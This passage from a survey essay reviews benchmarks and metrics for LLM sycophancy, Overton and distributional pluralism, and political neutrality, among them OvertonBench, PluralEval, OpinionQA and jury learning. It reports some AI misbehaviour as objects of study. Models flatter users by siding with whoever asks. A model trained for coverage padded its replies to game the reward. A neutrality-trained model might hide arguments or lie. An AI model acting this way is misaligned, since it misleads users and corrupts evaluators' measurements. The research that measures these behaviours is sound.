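The differences are large, but the human figures depend on where the replies came from. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used an LLM judge to score the human replies released with the benchmark. The judge rated 6.7% of replies to the at-fault Reddit posts as emotionally validating, compared with 19.3% of replies to the advice questions. The low rate for the Reddit posts is unsurprising, since the researchers chose posts where the community blamed the poster. Yet 64.6% of replies to the same posts accepted the poster's framing. People can evidently accept how someone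 describes a situation and still tell them they behaved badly, so a high score for accepting the framing isn't enough to show flattery.

A reply that validates less than a model's isn't always better, either. *FIGS* (2026) criticises ELEPHANT for counting warmth as sycophancy. Its researchers wrote deliberately cold replies that scored well on ELEPHANT's measures of validation, indirectness and framing, but most of them failed *FIGS*'s test of whether a reply validates an appropriate amount. *FIGS* also uses a different kind of reference, a conclusion that the evidence in the prompt supports. Someone still has to decide what the evidence supports, but others can examine the reasons for that decision, whereas a top comment's popularity provides no reasons to examine.

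Evaluators may not need to know who was right in a conflict to tell whether a model is flattering the user. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes moral sycophancy as taking the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is. ELEPHANT includes a separate test that presents a conflict from both perspectives. If each person gives a model the same facts and it tells both that they did nothing wrong, its verdict depends on who is asking. An evaluator can see this without a verdict from Reddit.

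## Can a model be judged by the range of views it covers?

When a parent asks whether to read a child's messages, a chatbot could explain that some people would never do it, some would do it only if there were signs of danger, and others would simply do it. An answer key that contains only "never" gives this reply little or no credit, but by one standard in pluralistic alignment it is the best of all. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, adopt three kinds of pluralism that Taylor Sorensen and co-authors distinguished in 2024:

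- **Overton pluralism:** one response presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a society finds acceptable at a given time.
- **Steerable pluralism:** a model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone asks it to adopt, such as that of a strict parent.
- **Distributional pluralism:** over repeated answers, a model gives each view as often as a stated population holds it. About 45 in every 100 replies to the message question would be "never".

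A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For example, a model that gives one view per response, in the same proportions as the population holds them, matches the population perfectly, but each parent who asks sees only one of the three answers.

The usual measure of Overton pluralism is coverage:

coverage = number of reasonable views the response represents / number of reasonable views.

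A reply that represents "never" and "only if there are signs of danger" has a coverage of 2/3. A weighted version adds the shares of people who hold the represented views, here 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80. The unweighted score counts every view equally, however many people hold it, while the weighted score penalises a model less for leaving out a rare one. For either score, the evaluator needs a list of reasonable views and a way to tell whether a response represents each one.

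### Asking people whether they feel represented

For their benchmark, OvertonBench, Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited 1,208 people in the United States, in a sample that matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. The benchmark had 60 questions, 15 of them political and 45 about subjects such as religion, family and work. Each person took three questions, so about 60 people answered each one. They wrote a short answer, rated from 1 to 5 how well replies by eight LLMs represented their perspective, and voted on at least ten of the other participants' answers.

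The researchers used the votes to sort people into opinion clusters, with a method adapted from Polis, and treated each cluster as one viewpoint. A response covers a viewpoint if the cluster's members rate it at least 4 on average. The people who hold a view decide whether a response represents it, which is an advantage over leaving the decision to an expert or an LLM judge.

One question asked whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. The respondents formed six clusters. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them: the roughly 61% of respondents who wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, and the roughly 5% who accepted some regulation but also affirmed gun rights. Its coverage was 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage was 0.61 + 0.05, or about 0.66. The other seven models scored zero because they covered none of the clusters, including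 the largest.

Over all 60 questions, the models' average coverage was 0.35 to 0.41. The figure rises to 0.69 if a view counts as covered when any of the eight models represented it, so some models covered views that others missed. The ranking of the models is less informative, because only Gemma 3-27B differed clearly from the average and the order depended on the subject. On the political questions, o4-mini came first and DeepSeek V3 last, but on the others DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini second from last.

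The weighted scores are more surprising. A model that satisfied only the largest cluster on every question would score 0.524, because that cluster contained 52% of respondents on average. Only DeepSeek V3 did better, at 0.530. The other seven models scored between 0.43 and 0.52. Neglect of minorities can't fully explain these lower scores, since the models must often have failed to satisfy the largest cluster too.

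Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who share a view don't always agree on whether a reply represents it. The scoring rule makes this disagreement a bigger problem for large clusters. Suppose half the people with a view would rate a reply 5 and the other half would rate it 2. A cluster with one member then has a 50% chance of reaching a mean of 4, but a cluster of 30 has only about a 5% chance. But larger clusters gave slightly higher ratings on average (a correlation of 0.25), so the models' replies weren't generally worse for them.

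Some clusters have only one member. On universal basic income, DeepSeek V3 covered one of six views, for a coverage of 0.17, but its weighted coverage was only 0.017. With about 60 respondents, that means one person held the view. The unweighted score gave this person's rating as much influence as the combined ratings of the largest group.

The threshold also differs from the paper's own definition, which counts a view as covered if most of the people who hold it feel represented. If three members of a cluster rate a reply 5 and two rate it 1, most of them feel fully represented, but the mean is 3.4, so the view counts as missing. The researchers tried thresholds from 3.6 to 4.0 and found that the top three models stayed the same. That supports the comparison between models, but we should be careful about reading 0.4 as "the model includes 40% of reasonable views".

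The eight models in the human study date from 2025 or slightly earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them. To score later models without a new survey, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how each participant would rate a reply to the political questions. When they tested this method on the original models, it ranked them much as people had (a correlation of 0.88). But it scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.33 when people's ratings gave 0.23, a large error given that the human scores on these questions ran only from 0.22 to 0.36. By this method, Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, compared with 0.36 for o4-mini, so these newer models showed no clear improvement.

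### Taking the views from Reddit

Surveys are expensive, so another approach is to collect views that people have already written down. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana et al., 2026) does this with PluralEval, which uses about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal conflicts. A language model splits each comment into "atomic" opinions, which are single claims that can stand alone. The system then groups similar claims and summarizes each group. Coverage is the share of these summaries that the tested model's reply supports, as judged by a language model.

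The main finding is that coverage falls when the user states a belief. A parent who writes "I think children have no right to privacy" would tend to get fewer opposing views than a parent who only asks the question. Stating a belief also affected how well models judged the popularity of opinions. In one test on the forum r/AmITheAsshole, GPT-4.1 correctly picked the more popular of two opinions 77.4% of the time without a stated belief and 71.2% of the time with one.

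Reviewers of the paper had several doubts, including that nobody had shown that people would consider replies with higher PluralEval scores more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that a person would need to know every view in the crowd to judge this, which is hard to arrange. OvertonBench largely avoids the difficulty by asking people only about their own view.

Another doubt was whether the LLM matched opinions accurately. In a check on 100 pairs, it agreed with human raters 80% of the time. In most of its errors, it wrongly accepted an opinion that was on the same topic but differed in substance. The researchers argue that this leniency applies to all models, so comparisons between them still hold. But a model that writes vague replies could benefit more than one that writes precise replies.

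A reviewer also objected that the main test pools coverage over several replies to the same prompt, although a user normally sees only one. If three replies each give a different answer to the message question, their pooled coverage is 100%, but each parent has read only one view. Other concerns were that some groups of claims might be paraphrases of each other, that the coverage score ignores how common a view is, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male. The researchers agreed to describe their results as specific to Reddit.

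Most of these problems affect the absolute scores more than the finding about stated beliefs. That finding comes from comparing the same models on the same threads, with and without the belief, so a lenient matcher or an unrepresentative forum probably distorts both figures similarly.

Pooled coverage can also be high even when rare views seldom appear. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compares book reviews by people with reviews by five LLMs. It groups the sentences of the human reviews by meaning, then checks which groups also appear in the models' reviews. Some models came close to covering the whole range, especially with suitable prompts, but they still expressed the rarer perspectives much less often than people did.

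### Training a model to cover more

If coverage is a good target, developers can also train for it. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, started from about 31,000 descriptions of social situations, each with at least five views on it. A model wrote several replies to each prompt, and each reply earned a reward with three parts:

1. Up to 1.5 points for coverage. A smaller model measured the similarity between the views in the reply and the reference views, and paired them one to one, so that a single sentence couldn't count as two views.
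2. Up to 0.3 points for uniqueness, which is the share of the reply's views that don't repeat each other.
3. Up to 0.2 points for following the required format.

Training then made the model more likely to produce replies like the ones with above-average rewards.

The researchers tested the result on new situations from the same dataset, estimating on a scale from 0 to 100 how fully each reply expressed the reference views. They also tested it using OvertonBench's questions and opinion clusters, with an LLM judge in place of people.

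| Model | Match with reference views | Coverage on OvertonBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted for several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | **47.2** | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted for several perspectives | 39.2 | **0.44** |

Training clearly helped the small model, including on questions from outside the dataset. But the model beat the much larger GPT-5.4 only on the kind of material it had trained on. A language model wrote most of the reference views for that material, and people checked them afterwards, so a high score in the first column means agreement with a mostly machine-written list.

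We can't compare the figures in the last column with OvertonBench's original 0.35 to 0.41, because Fu and colleagues changed the judge's instructions. The original judge predicts whether a person would feel that the whole response represents their view, which Fu and colleagues point out often favours a reply that takes one side over a reply that presents several. They told their judge to look for at least one clear perspective that matches the person's opinion, and not to mark a reply down just for including others.

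Suppose a reply gives one paragraph to each answer to the message question. A parent whose answer is "never" might rate it 3 out of 5, because two-thirds of it argues for something else. The original judge should predict that 3, and the view would count as missing. The altered judge could give it a 4, because the reply clearly states the parent's view. The altered version is closer to the definition of Overton pluralism, which requires only that a response include each view. However, OvertonBench's participants answered the original question, so we can't use their ratings to measure the altered judge's accuracy.

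Fu and colleagues also saw how a model can game coverage. When they removed the reward for uniqueness, a smaller model padded its replies to pick up more matches, and the replies kept getting longer during training. With the reward, their length leveled off and coverage was about the same. An evaluator who reports coverage should therefore also report length and repetition.

### Neutrality as a rival target

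Companies and governments have shown more interest in neutrality than in the range of views a model covers. In July 2025 the White House required government contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI, and several developers now run their own neutrality tests. But a model can be neutral without covering any views, as when a chatbot refuses to discuss gun control.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared coverage with political slant, using scores from a study in which people judged pairs of replies to political prompts. The Hoover Institution reports that the study collected 180,126 judgments and that people, even Democrats, saw nearly all leading models as left-leaning. Among the seven models in both studies, those with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality).

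This correlation is weak evidence of a trade-off. If there were no real relationship, a correlation at least this strong among seven models would still turn up by chance more than a third of the time. o4-mini does illustrate that the two scores measure different things. It had the highest coverage on the political questions but was among the models people found most slanted.

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) measures neutrality more directly, by how often a model declines to take a side. Its No-Consensus Benchmark draws on ten datasets of questions with two defensible answers, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. The study tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in three roles. As answerers, models could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. As judges, they compared or scored short arguments for each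 side. In debates, two copies of a model argued and a third picked a winner or declared a tie.

Models were mostly neutral when they answered questions themselves, but they took sides much more often when they compared two arguments or judged a debate. How often a judge declared a tie depended little on which models were debating. Some of these verdicts may have been about the quality of the arguments rather than the issue, since the researchers noticed that judges paid attention to reasoning and presentation. The models are also old now. The result still matters to anyone who uses an LLM to judge pluralism, because a model that gives balanced answers may be biased as a judge.

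The neutral answers also depended on the options offered. In an early test without a neutral option, GPT-4o often picked a side. Radharapu and colleagues don't think every disagreement calls for neutrality. Countries have different alcohol laws, for example, and a developer may reasonably want a model to follow the local ones.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a more demanding definition, "maximum equal approval". A reply should win approval from as many people as possible on each side, and from the same percentage of each side. Like Polis's group-informed rule, this favours replies with support in every group over replies that only a large group likes. Stray rejects the idea that a neutral AI is one that never changes anybody's mind, because a model trained to have no effect on how people vote might achieve this by hiding good arguments or even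 lying.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turn this into a procedure. The evaluator first discards any reply that some other reply beats on one side without doing worse on the other. Among the replies that remain, the evaluator picks the one with the smallest gap between the sides. With invented figures:

| Reply | Approval on side 1 | Approval on side 2 |
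|---|---|---|
| Argues for side 1 | 80% | 35% |
| Argues for side 2 | 30% | 78% |
| Presents both sides | 68% | 66% |
| Refuses to answer | 25% | 25% |

The refusal has no gap, but the evaluator discards it because both sides prefer the reply that presents both sides. That reply then wins with a gap of two points.

To test this on real replies, Stray and colleagues chose 20 divisive US issues, such as abortion and immigration, and adapted 200 prompts from Reddit posts. Five models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered every prompt in their usual way. GPT 5.4 also wrote one reply for each side and a balanced reply with a short paragraph from each perspective. Then 7,434 people stated their position on four issues and rated one reply on each.

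Every issue had at least one reply that did well on both sides, and the balanced reply was most often the one with maximum equal approval. On average, its approval differed by less than 5% between the sides. Its approval was also less than 10% below that of replies that argued for the rater's own side. The models' usual replies got more approval from liberals than from conservatives, except for Grok's, whose lean varied by issue. Approval was lower when the user's question was politically charged.

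This is strong evidence that people who disagree about an issue can still approve of the same reply. It is weaker evidence about particular replies, since only about 19 people, counting both sides, rated each one. The study also split people into two sides per issue, though the definition extends to more than two groups. For the message question, a reply with one paragraph for "never" and one for "yes" might do well on this test while leaving out the view of the 35 people who said "only if there are signs of danger".

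Stray and colleagues object to coverage because it always improves when a reply adds another perspective, even though the extra view can annoy other readers and make the reply too long. The objection applies to the formula, but less to OvertonBench's human study, where a view counts only if its holders rate the reply highly, and they might give a long list a low rating.

Their data raise a different problem for OvertonBench. Participants also rated whether a reply was biased, was fair, summarised the issue well and included their view, and all these ratings correlated strongly with approval. People may not distinguish very well between a reply that represents them and a reply they like. If so, some of what OvertonBench counts as missing viewpoints could be dislike of the reply.

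### Does coverage avoid the problems of a consensus reference?

The most obvious objection to coverage is that clustering is another form of aggregation. Suppose the 35 people who answered "only if there are signs of danger" include some who would act on signs of self-harm and others who would act on a smell of cannabis. A reply that satisfies everyone except the 20 who said "yes" has a coverage of 2/3 if the clustering method keeps these two groups together and 3/4 if it separates them, even though everyone's opinions are the same in both cases.

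Poole-Dayan and colleagues have some evidence that their clusters are real. People approved of 85% of the statements they voted on from their own cluster and 49% of those from other clusters, though 49% is high enough to suggest that many clusters overlap. The number of clusters varied widely, from 3 on transgender rights to 19 on firing government workers, with about 60 people per topic. Using a language model to identify the clusters may not help, since Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) found in *PERSPECTRA* that models tend to overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints in a set of arguments.

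An evaluator can reduce the problem by setting a minimum cluster size, or by also reporting the share of individuals who feel represented, a measure that doesn't need clusters. Even with rough clusters, coverage preserves more disagreement than a single answer does. A model that always says "never" would get full marks against a plurality answer key but cover at most one view in three.

Someone also has to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and co-authors call an answer reasonable if some evidence supports it, though not conclusively, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Because either test is enough, the definition admits unpopular views with some evidence behind them, but also popular prejudices, such as the anti-Roma views that Talat and colleagues cited in criticizing Delphi. OvertonBench doesn't apply either test to individual views. It chooses questions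 that seem to be about values and then counts every cluster, including those with only one member.

The population matters too, because a view can be ordinary in one country and shocking in another. Wu and Bodhwani found only four studies of Overton pluralism that met their criteria, and none examined coverage by country or subgroup. OvertonBench measures coverage of views in the United States, even though many of its questions came from people around the world.

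Defenders of coverage can reply that using a consensus reference involves the same decision, but less visibly. An evaluator who uses "never" as the only right answer treats every other view as wrong without having to say why. If the evaluator publishes a list of views instead, critics can point to any that are missing or don't belong. This is a good reply as long as the evaluator publishes the list and explains what was left out.

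The most serious worry is false balance. If a reply gives equal space to a well-supported claim and a weak one, readers may think the evidence is evenly divided. Stray and colleagues respond by limiting their method to questions of value. For example, they ask whether people favour carbon taxes, not whether the climate is changing. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) also matches the approach to the question. It uses no special approach for factual questions about voting, refusal for harmful requests, and a range of reasonable views only for matters of political opinion.

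Sorting questions this way helps, but the boundary is hard to draw. The No-Consensus Benchmark includes the question of whether Adam and Eve were historical figures, and Radharapu and colleagues admit that people may disagree about whether it belongs there. Questions of value also depend on facts. One person might oppose carbon taxes as unfair to poor households, and another because they think carbon dioxide does not affect the climate. A good reply would present the fairness argument and correct the mistake about the climate. But people who hold the mistaken view would probably not feel represented by a correction, so the model could lose marks under OvertonBench's rule for being accurate.

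Weighting views by popularity doesn't solve this, since many people can hold the same false belief. An evaluator could instead score accuracy separately and give credit for a view whenever the reply describes it fairly, even if the reply also disputes a factual claim behind it. Fu and colleagues' altered judge comes closer to this than the original, although its instructions don't mention accuracy.

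A list of views can also mislead people about how common each one is. In the gun-control example, a reply with one paragraph per cluster would give as much space to a view held by 5% of respondents as to one held by 61%. Stating the percentages would correct this without leaving out any view, though the model would need to have those figures.

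## Can a model be judged by matching shares of opinion or by adopting a stated perspective?

An evaluator can find out whether a model has figures on how opinion is divided by comparing its shares of opinion with a survey's. The same comparison tests for distributional pluralism. To test for steerable pluralism, the evaluator names a perspective, such as that of parents in Brazil, and checks whether the model's answers fit it. Many studies combine the two tests because people within a named group also disagree with each other.

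### Getting shares out of a model

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. If a question has options A, B and C, the evaluator can read the probabilities of those three letters and rescale them to add up to 100%. Some companies don't reveal these probabilities, but the evaluator can still ask the question many times and count the answers. This estimates the same probabilities if the model answers immediately and the sampling settings don't distort them. Alternatively, the evaluator can ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option.

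In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) used a biased coin to show how much these methods' results can differ. They told models the chance of heads and asked for a simulated flip. The probabilities the models assigned to "H" and "T" were far from the ones in the prompt. The models did much better when they stated the chances or wrote out 30 flips in one reply. Writing a sequence likely helps in part because the model can balance each new flip against the earlier ones.

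The researchers then asked models to answer survey questions as groups such as Democrats or the people of a given country. These are some of the average total variation distances from the real shares, where lower is better:

| Model | Token probabilities | 30 answers in one reply | Stated shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | **0.455** | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | **0.278** | **0.229** |

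Of the three models, GPT-4 ranks last when judged by token probabilities but first when judged by the shares it states. Giving every option an equal share, which requires no knowledge of the group, would have produced a distance of 0.363, and all three models did worse than that by token probabilities. Much of GPT-4's poor result came from overconfidence. Mathematically flattening its probabilities reduced its distance to 0.273, though the same adjustment barely helped Llama.

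The shares of opinion a model reports are evidence of what it knows about public opinion. Asking it the question itself many times shows what answers its users would get. A chatbot could correctly report that 45% of people say "never" and still say "never" to every parent. Similarly, the models that simulated a South Korean citizens' panel knew what the real panel had recommended but produced the opposite result.

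Meister and colleagues also had crowd workers guess the shares. On two of the three datasets, GPT-4's stated shares were closer to the truth than people's guesses were (0.204 away, compared with 0.250). The researchers don't find this reassuring, because people are poor at guessing what their political opponents think, and nobody would replace a survey with such guesses.

### Measuring the distance to a survey

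Total variation distance ignores the order of the options. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, explain why that can mislead. Suppose everyone answers "a great deal". A model that always says "a fair amount" and one that always says "not at all" are then equally wrong. The researchers used the Wasserstein distance instead, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of shares into the other, when moving everyone by one option costs 1. For ordered options, it is

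W = Σ |F(y) − G(y)|,

where F(y) and G(y) are the shares of people and of model answers at or below option y. With N options, the alignment score is 1 − W/(N − 1), and a perfect match scores 1.

In the message question, a model with shares of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15 has a distance of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 and a score of 0.95. A model that always answers "never" scores 0.625. But a model that picks one of the three answers at random scores 0.875, although it uses no information about parents. A score that looks high on this scale can therefore mean little without a comparison, such as the score for random answers.

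Another common choice is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far each set of shares is from the average of the two and, like total variation, ignores the order of the answers. No single number shows every kind of failure. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people's shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a model's are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives an answer that one person in ten chose. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting missing answers separately.

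### OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and the narrowing of answers

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in polls by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They used the probabilities that nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs assigned to answer tokens to compare the models' opinions with those of the US public and 60 groups within it. All 60 groups were closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

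Models trained on human feedback were often further away than "base" models, which are trained only to predict text. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on one option. Its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates, without the disagreement among them. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. An evaluator who scored it against the most common Democratic answers would have concluded that it represented Democrats very well.

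In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, whose answers were closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The model also put far too much probability on a single answer. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%, although 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it.

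Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, compared base models with versions that had gone through alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give replies people prefer. On questions from GlobalOpinionQA, these were the Jensen–Shannon distances from US opinion:

| Model | Before alignment training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 |
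| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The distances from Japanese and German opinion rose too. The only exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, and the researchers weren't sure that the two GPT-3 versions were a before-and-after pair. They suggest that the distances usually rose because a base model learns to produce each answer about as often as people write it, and training on preferences doesn't tend to preserve those frequencies.

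Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) responded in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that much of the lost variety reappears within individual answers. They put 434 contested yes-or-no questions to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, five times each. The base version's answers averaged 37 words and mostly said either yes or no. The chat version's answers averaged 412 words and usually presented both sides, though its five answers to a question were more alike.

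They also used 50 open-ended questions to look for useful content that the chat version had dropped. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base reply was and how much of it the chat reply covered. Base replies with a lot of material missing from the chat reply tended to be unhelpful, and some were irrelevant or garbled. This is good evidence that measuring raw variety overstates how much useful content alignment training removes. It is weaker evidence that no viewpoint disappears, because if GPT-4 rated an unpopular opinion as unhelpful, the test would count its loss as an improvement.

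The two sets of findings are compatible. A multiple-choice survey forces the model to give one letter, so a model that would explain both sides in a paragraph may look certain. But a two-sided reply can still leave out a third view or not show how many people hold each view.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA are still widely used, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Newer studies question models differently and cover a different number of countries. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) used 144 World Values Survey questions with answers from 66 countries and regions. It asked models to state the share of people who gave each answer, and scored their estimates with the Wasserstein method.

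GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862, with several other models close behind. No model was close to public opinion in every country. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. It was not especially close to opinion in China, where its developer is based.

The researchers also averaged the shares of all the countries and used the result as a baseline for DeepSeek-R1. For most countries, this world average was closer to local opinion than the model was. This comparison is more informative than the scores alone, because even random answers can score well. The survey's results are also public, so a model that gives accurate shares may partly be reproducing published tables.

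Multiple-choice questions can't show how varied a model's writing is. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) introduces a method for open-ended text. Software converts each text into a point, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. A human text counts as covered if some model text lies within a fixed distance of it. The method also measures how many of the model's texts lie near some human text.

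One of their examples is about uses for a rope. Four people suggest "lasso cattle", "lasso cows and steer", "create a swing" and "wear it as a belt". A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing and using the rope as a lash. The model's answers cover three of the four human answers, and two of its three are close to a human answer.

No model could be expected to cover everything, so the researchers also measured how much a second group of human texts, equal in number to the model's, covered of the first. These are the averages for five models:

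| Task | Covered by models | Covered by other people | Model texts near a human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for objects | 0.352 | 0.889 | 0.944 |
| Listing unrelated words | 0.386 | 0.894 | 0.977 |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 0.467 | 0.885 | 0.966 |

The models rarely wrote anything unlike human writing, but they kept to the most typical part of it. In the fan fiction, they more often failed to cover passages with characters from outside the Harry Potter books or with fragmentary prose. Sampling more randomly raised coverage of unusual uses from 0.208 to 0.495, but it also produced more answers unlike any human one. Even the pooled texts of several models had lower coverage than the human sample.

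All five models were fairly small, with up to 32 billion parameters, and much weaker than today's best, so the gap may be a different size in stronger models. The method also measures the range of stories a model writes but not the share of each kind, so a model could cover every kind and still write the rare ones far too often.

### Testing whether a model adopts a perspective

A model that changes its answers when someone says "answer as a Russian" has responded to the instruction, but it may not have become more like Russians. Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring the improvement:

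improvement = distance(default answers, group's answers) − distance(steered answers, group's answers).

A positive number means the instruction brought the model closer to the group. They also check that the result holds when the instruction is reworded, and that the model's answers hardly change on questions where the group hardly differs from everyone else.

Durmus and colleagues found a question on which telling a model to answer as someone from Russia produced a stereotype. The question was whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. The model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% with the instruction. About 31% of Russians, and a similar share of Americans, had chosen that answer, so the instruction moved the model from 30 points too low to 43 points too high. It gave "morally acceptable" a probability of only 0.5%, although 42% of Russians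 had chosen it. Across the whole dataset, the same kind of instruction did bring the model closer to Russian opinion, so an average score would have hidden this stereotype.

Meister and colleagues found another in people's taste in books. They asked 346 people how likely they were to read various books. About 12% of Democrats' answers were "very likely" and 33% were "very unlikely". Models told to answer as Democrats gave 25% and 13%, which overstated Democrats' interest in the books. The error shrank considerably when the prompt included the group's real answers to five similar questions.

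Real answers helped in the global study too. Liu and colleagues tried to bring GPT-5 closer to opinion in China:

| Prompt | Score for China |
|---|---|
| In English, no mention of China | 0.835 |
| In English, told to answer as someone from China | 0.895 |
| In English, with five real sets of answers as well | 0.900 |
| The same, in Chinese | 0.904 |

Liu and colleagues found that changing the language helped in more than 82% of 240 comparisons across models and countries. Durmus and colleagues had found that asking in Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't make a model's answers most similar to those of the language's speakers. The difference may come partly from method. Durmus and colleagues measured the token probabilities of one older model and had it translate the questions, while Liu and colleagues used the shares that models stated and the survey's official translations. The two teams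 also tested different things, since a model can move closer to Russian opinion and still be closer to American opinion.

Steering a model toward a group's perspective may improve its match with every group without making it fairer between them. Santurkar and colleagues tried three ways of describing a group and kept whichever worked best on each question. Most models then matched all the groups modestly better, but the groups they had matched worst before steering generally still had the worst match.

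When the perspective is a value or a policy, the evaluator has to check whether the model's reasons follow from it. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) studied models that make decisions for organisations. In one area, models were similarly accurate but differed greatly in how well their decision process matched the organisation's policy. For instance, a model could refuse the right loan applications while weighing the applicants' circumstances in a way the bank would reject. The answers alone would reveal this error only in cases where the model's weighing and the bank's policy lead to different decisions.

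### Choosing a panel or adding community models

Jury learning lets a developer or evaluator state openly whose views count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, applied it to toxic comments, using 107,620 comments with ratings from five people each and a total of 17,280 raters. It works as follows:

1. A model learns to predict how each individual rater would score a new comment, much as a film website predicts a customer's ratings. It uses the text, the rater's earlier scores and the rater's social characteristics.
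2. The evaluator fills 12 seats, for example with six women and six men, or with four Black jurors.
3. The system draws many juries that fit this description from the pool of raters, and averages the predicted scores within each.
4. It reports the verdict of the median jury, how individual jurors voted and how often other juries would have decided differently.

The researchers tested the predictions on comments not used to train the model, scored from 0 to 4. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment, was off by 0.90 on average. Adding information about the raters' social groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding the raters' individual identities reduced it to 0.61. Most of the gain came from treating jurors as individuals rather than as typical members of a group. The gain was also largest where the standard classifier did worst. For Black raters, the error fell from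 1.12 to 0.65.

The team then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, 16 of which could be analysed. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset's usual mix of raters. They reversed the standard classifier's decision on 14% of comments.

A jury's verdict is still a consensus reference, but critics can see the panel's make-up, the size of the dissent and the rule that combines the votes. That rule matters as much as who is on the panel. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules that ranges from scoring a reply by the jurors' average satisfaction to scoring it by the satisfaction of the least satisfied juror. If three jurors rate one reply 9, 9 and 2 and another 6, 6 and 6, the first has the higher average but the second has the higher minimum.

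The jurors are also only predictions. As with Delphi, the raters never agreed to the new judgments a system makes in their name. A company that used a simulated jury for important decisions would need to check it regularly against real people.

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) builds different perspectives into the system itself. A main language model works with six smaller community models, which the researchers trained on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media. The community models comment on each question, and the main model uses the comments in one of three ways. It can summarise them all, choose the one that best fits a requested perspective, or answer once per comment and average the resulting probabilities, weighted, for example, by each party's share of registered voters.

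In a steering test on OpinionQA with ChatGPT as the main model, the system's top answer matched a group's most common answer 56.4% of the time, compared with 53.1% for ChatGPT alone. On a task about whether a given value supports or opposes an action, the system's accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 65.9% for the best alternative method. On moral dilemmas, its distance from the target shares was on average 16.1% lower than the best alternative's.

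Two of these tests are less pluralistic than they sound. One checks whether the model matches a group's most common answer, so it still uses a plurality answer key, but from a smaller population. The other uses ambiguous moral dilemmas and compares the model's answers with an even split, which the researchers assumed without surveying people.

The design's main advantage is that a developer can add a model for a neglected community without retraining the main one. But someone has to decide what counts as a community. Wu and Bodhwani point out that if all components have equal weight, splitting one perspective into two gives it more influence, even if no one's opinion has changed. Fu and colleagues train one small model to present several views instead of using a separate model for each community. This is simpler to run but harder to inspect or extend.

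### Which target suits which task?

Matching shares makes most sense for simulating a population, for instance to test a questionnaire before paying for a real survey. The usual objection that a model may reproduce prejudice is weaker here, because if 15% of a population holds a racist view, a simulation that leaves it out will mislead the researchers who rely on it. The researchers should label the model's output as a description of opinion.

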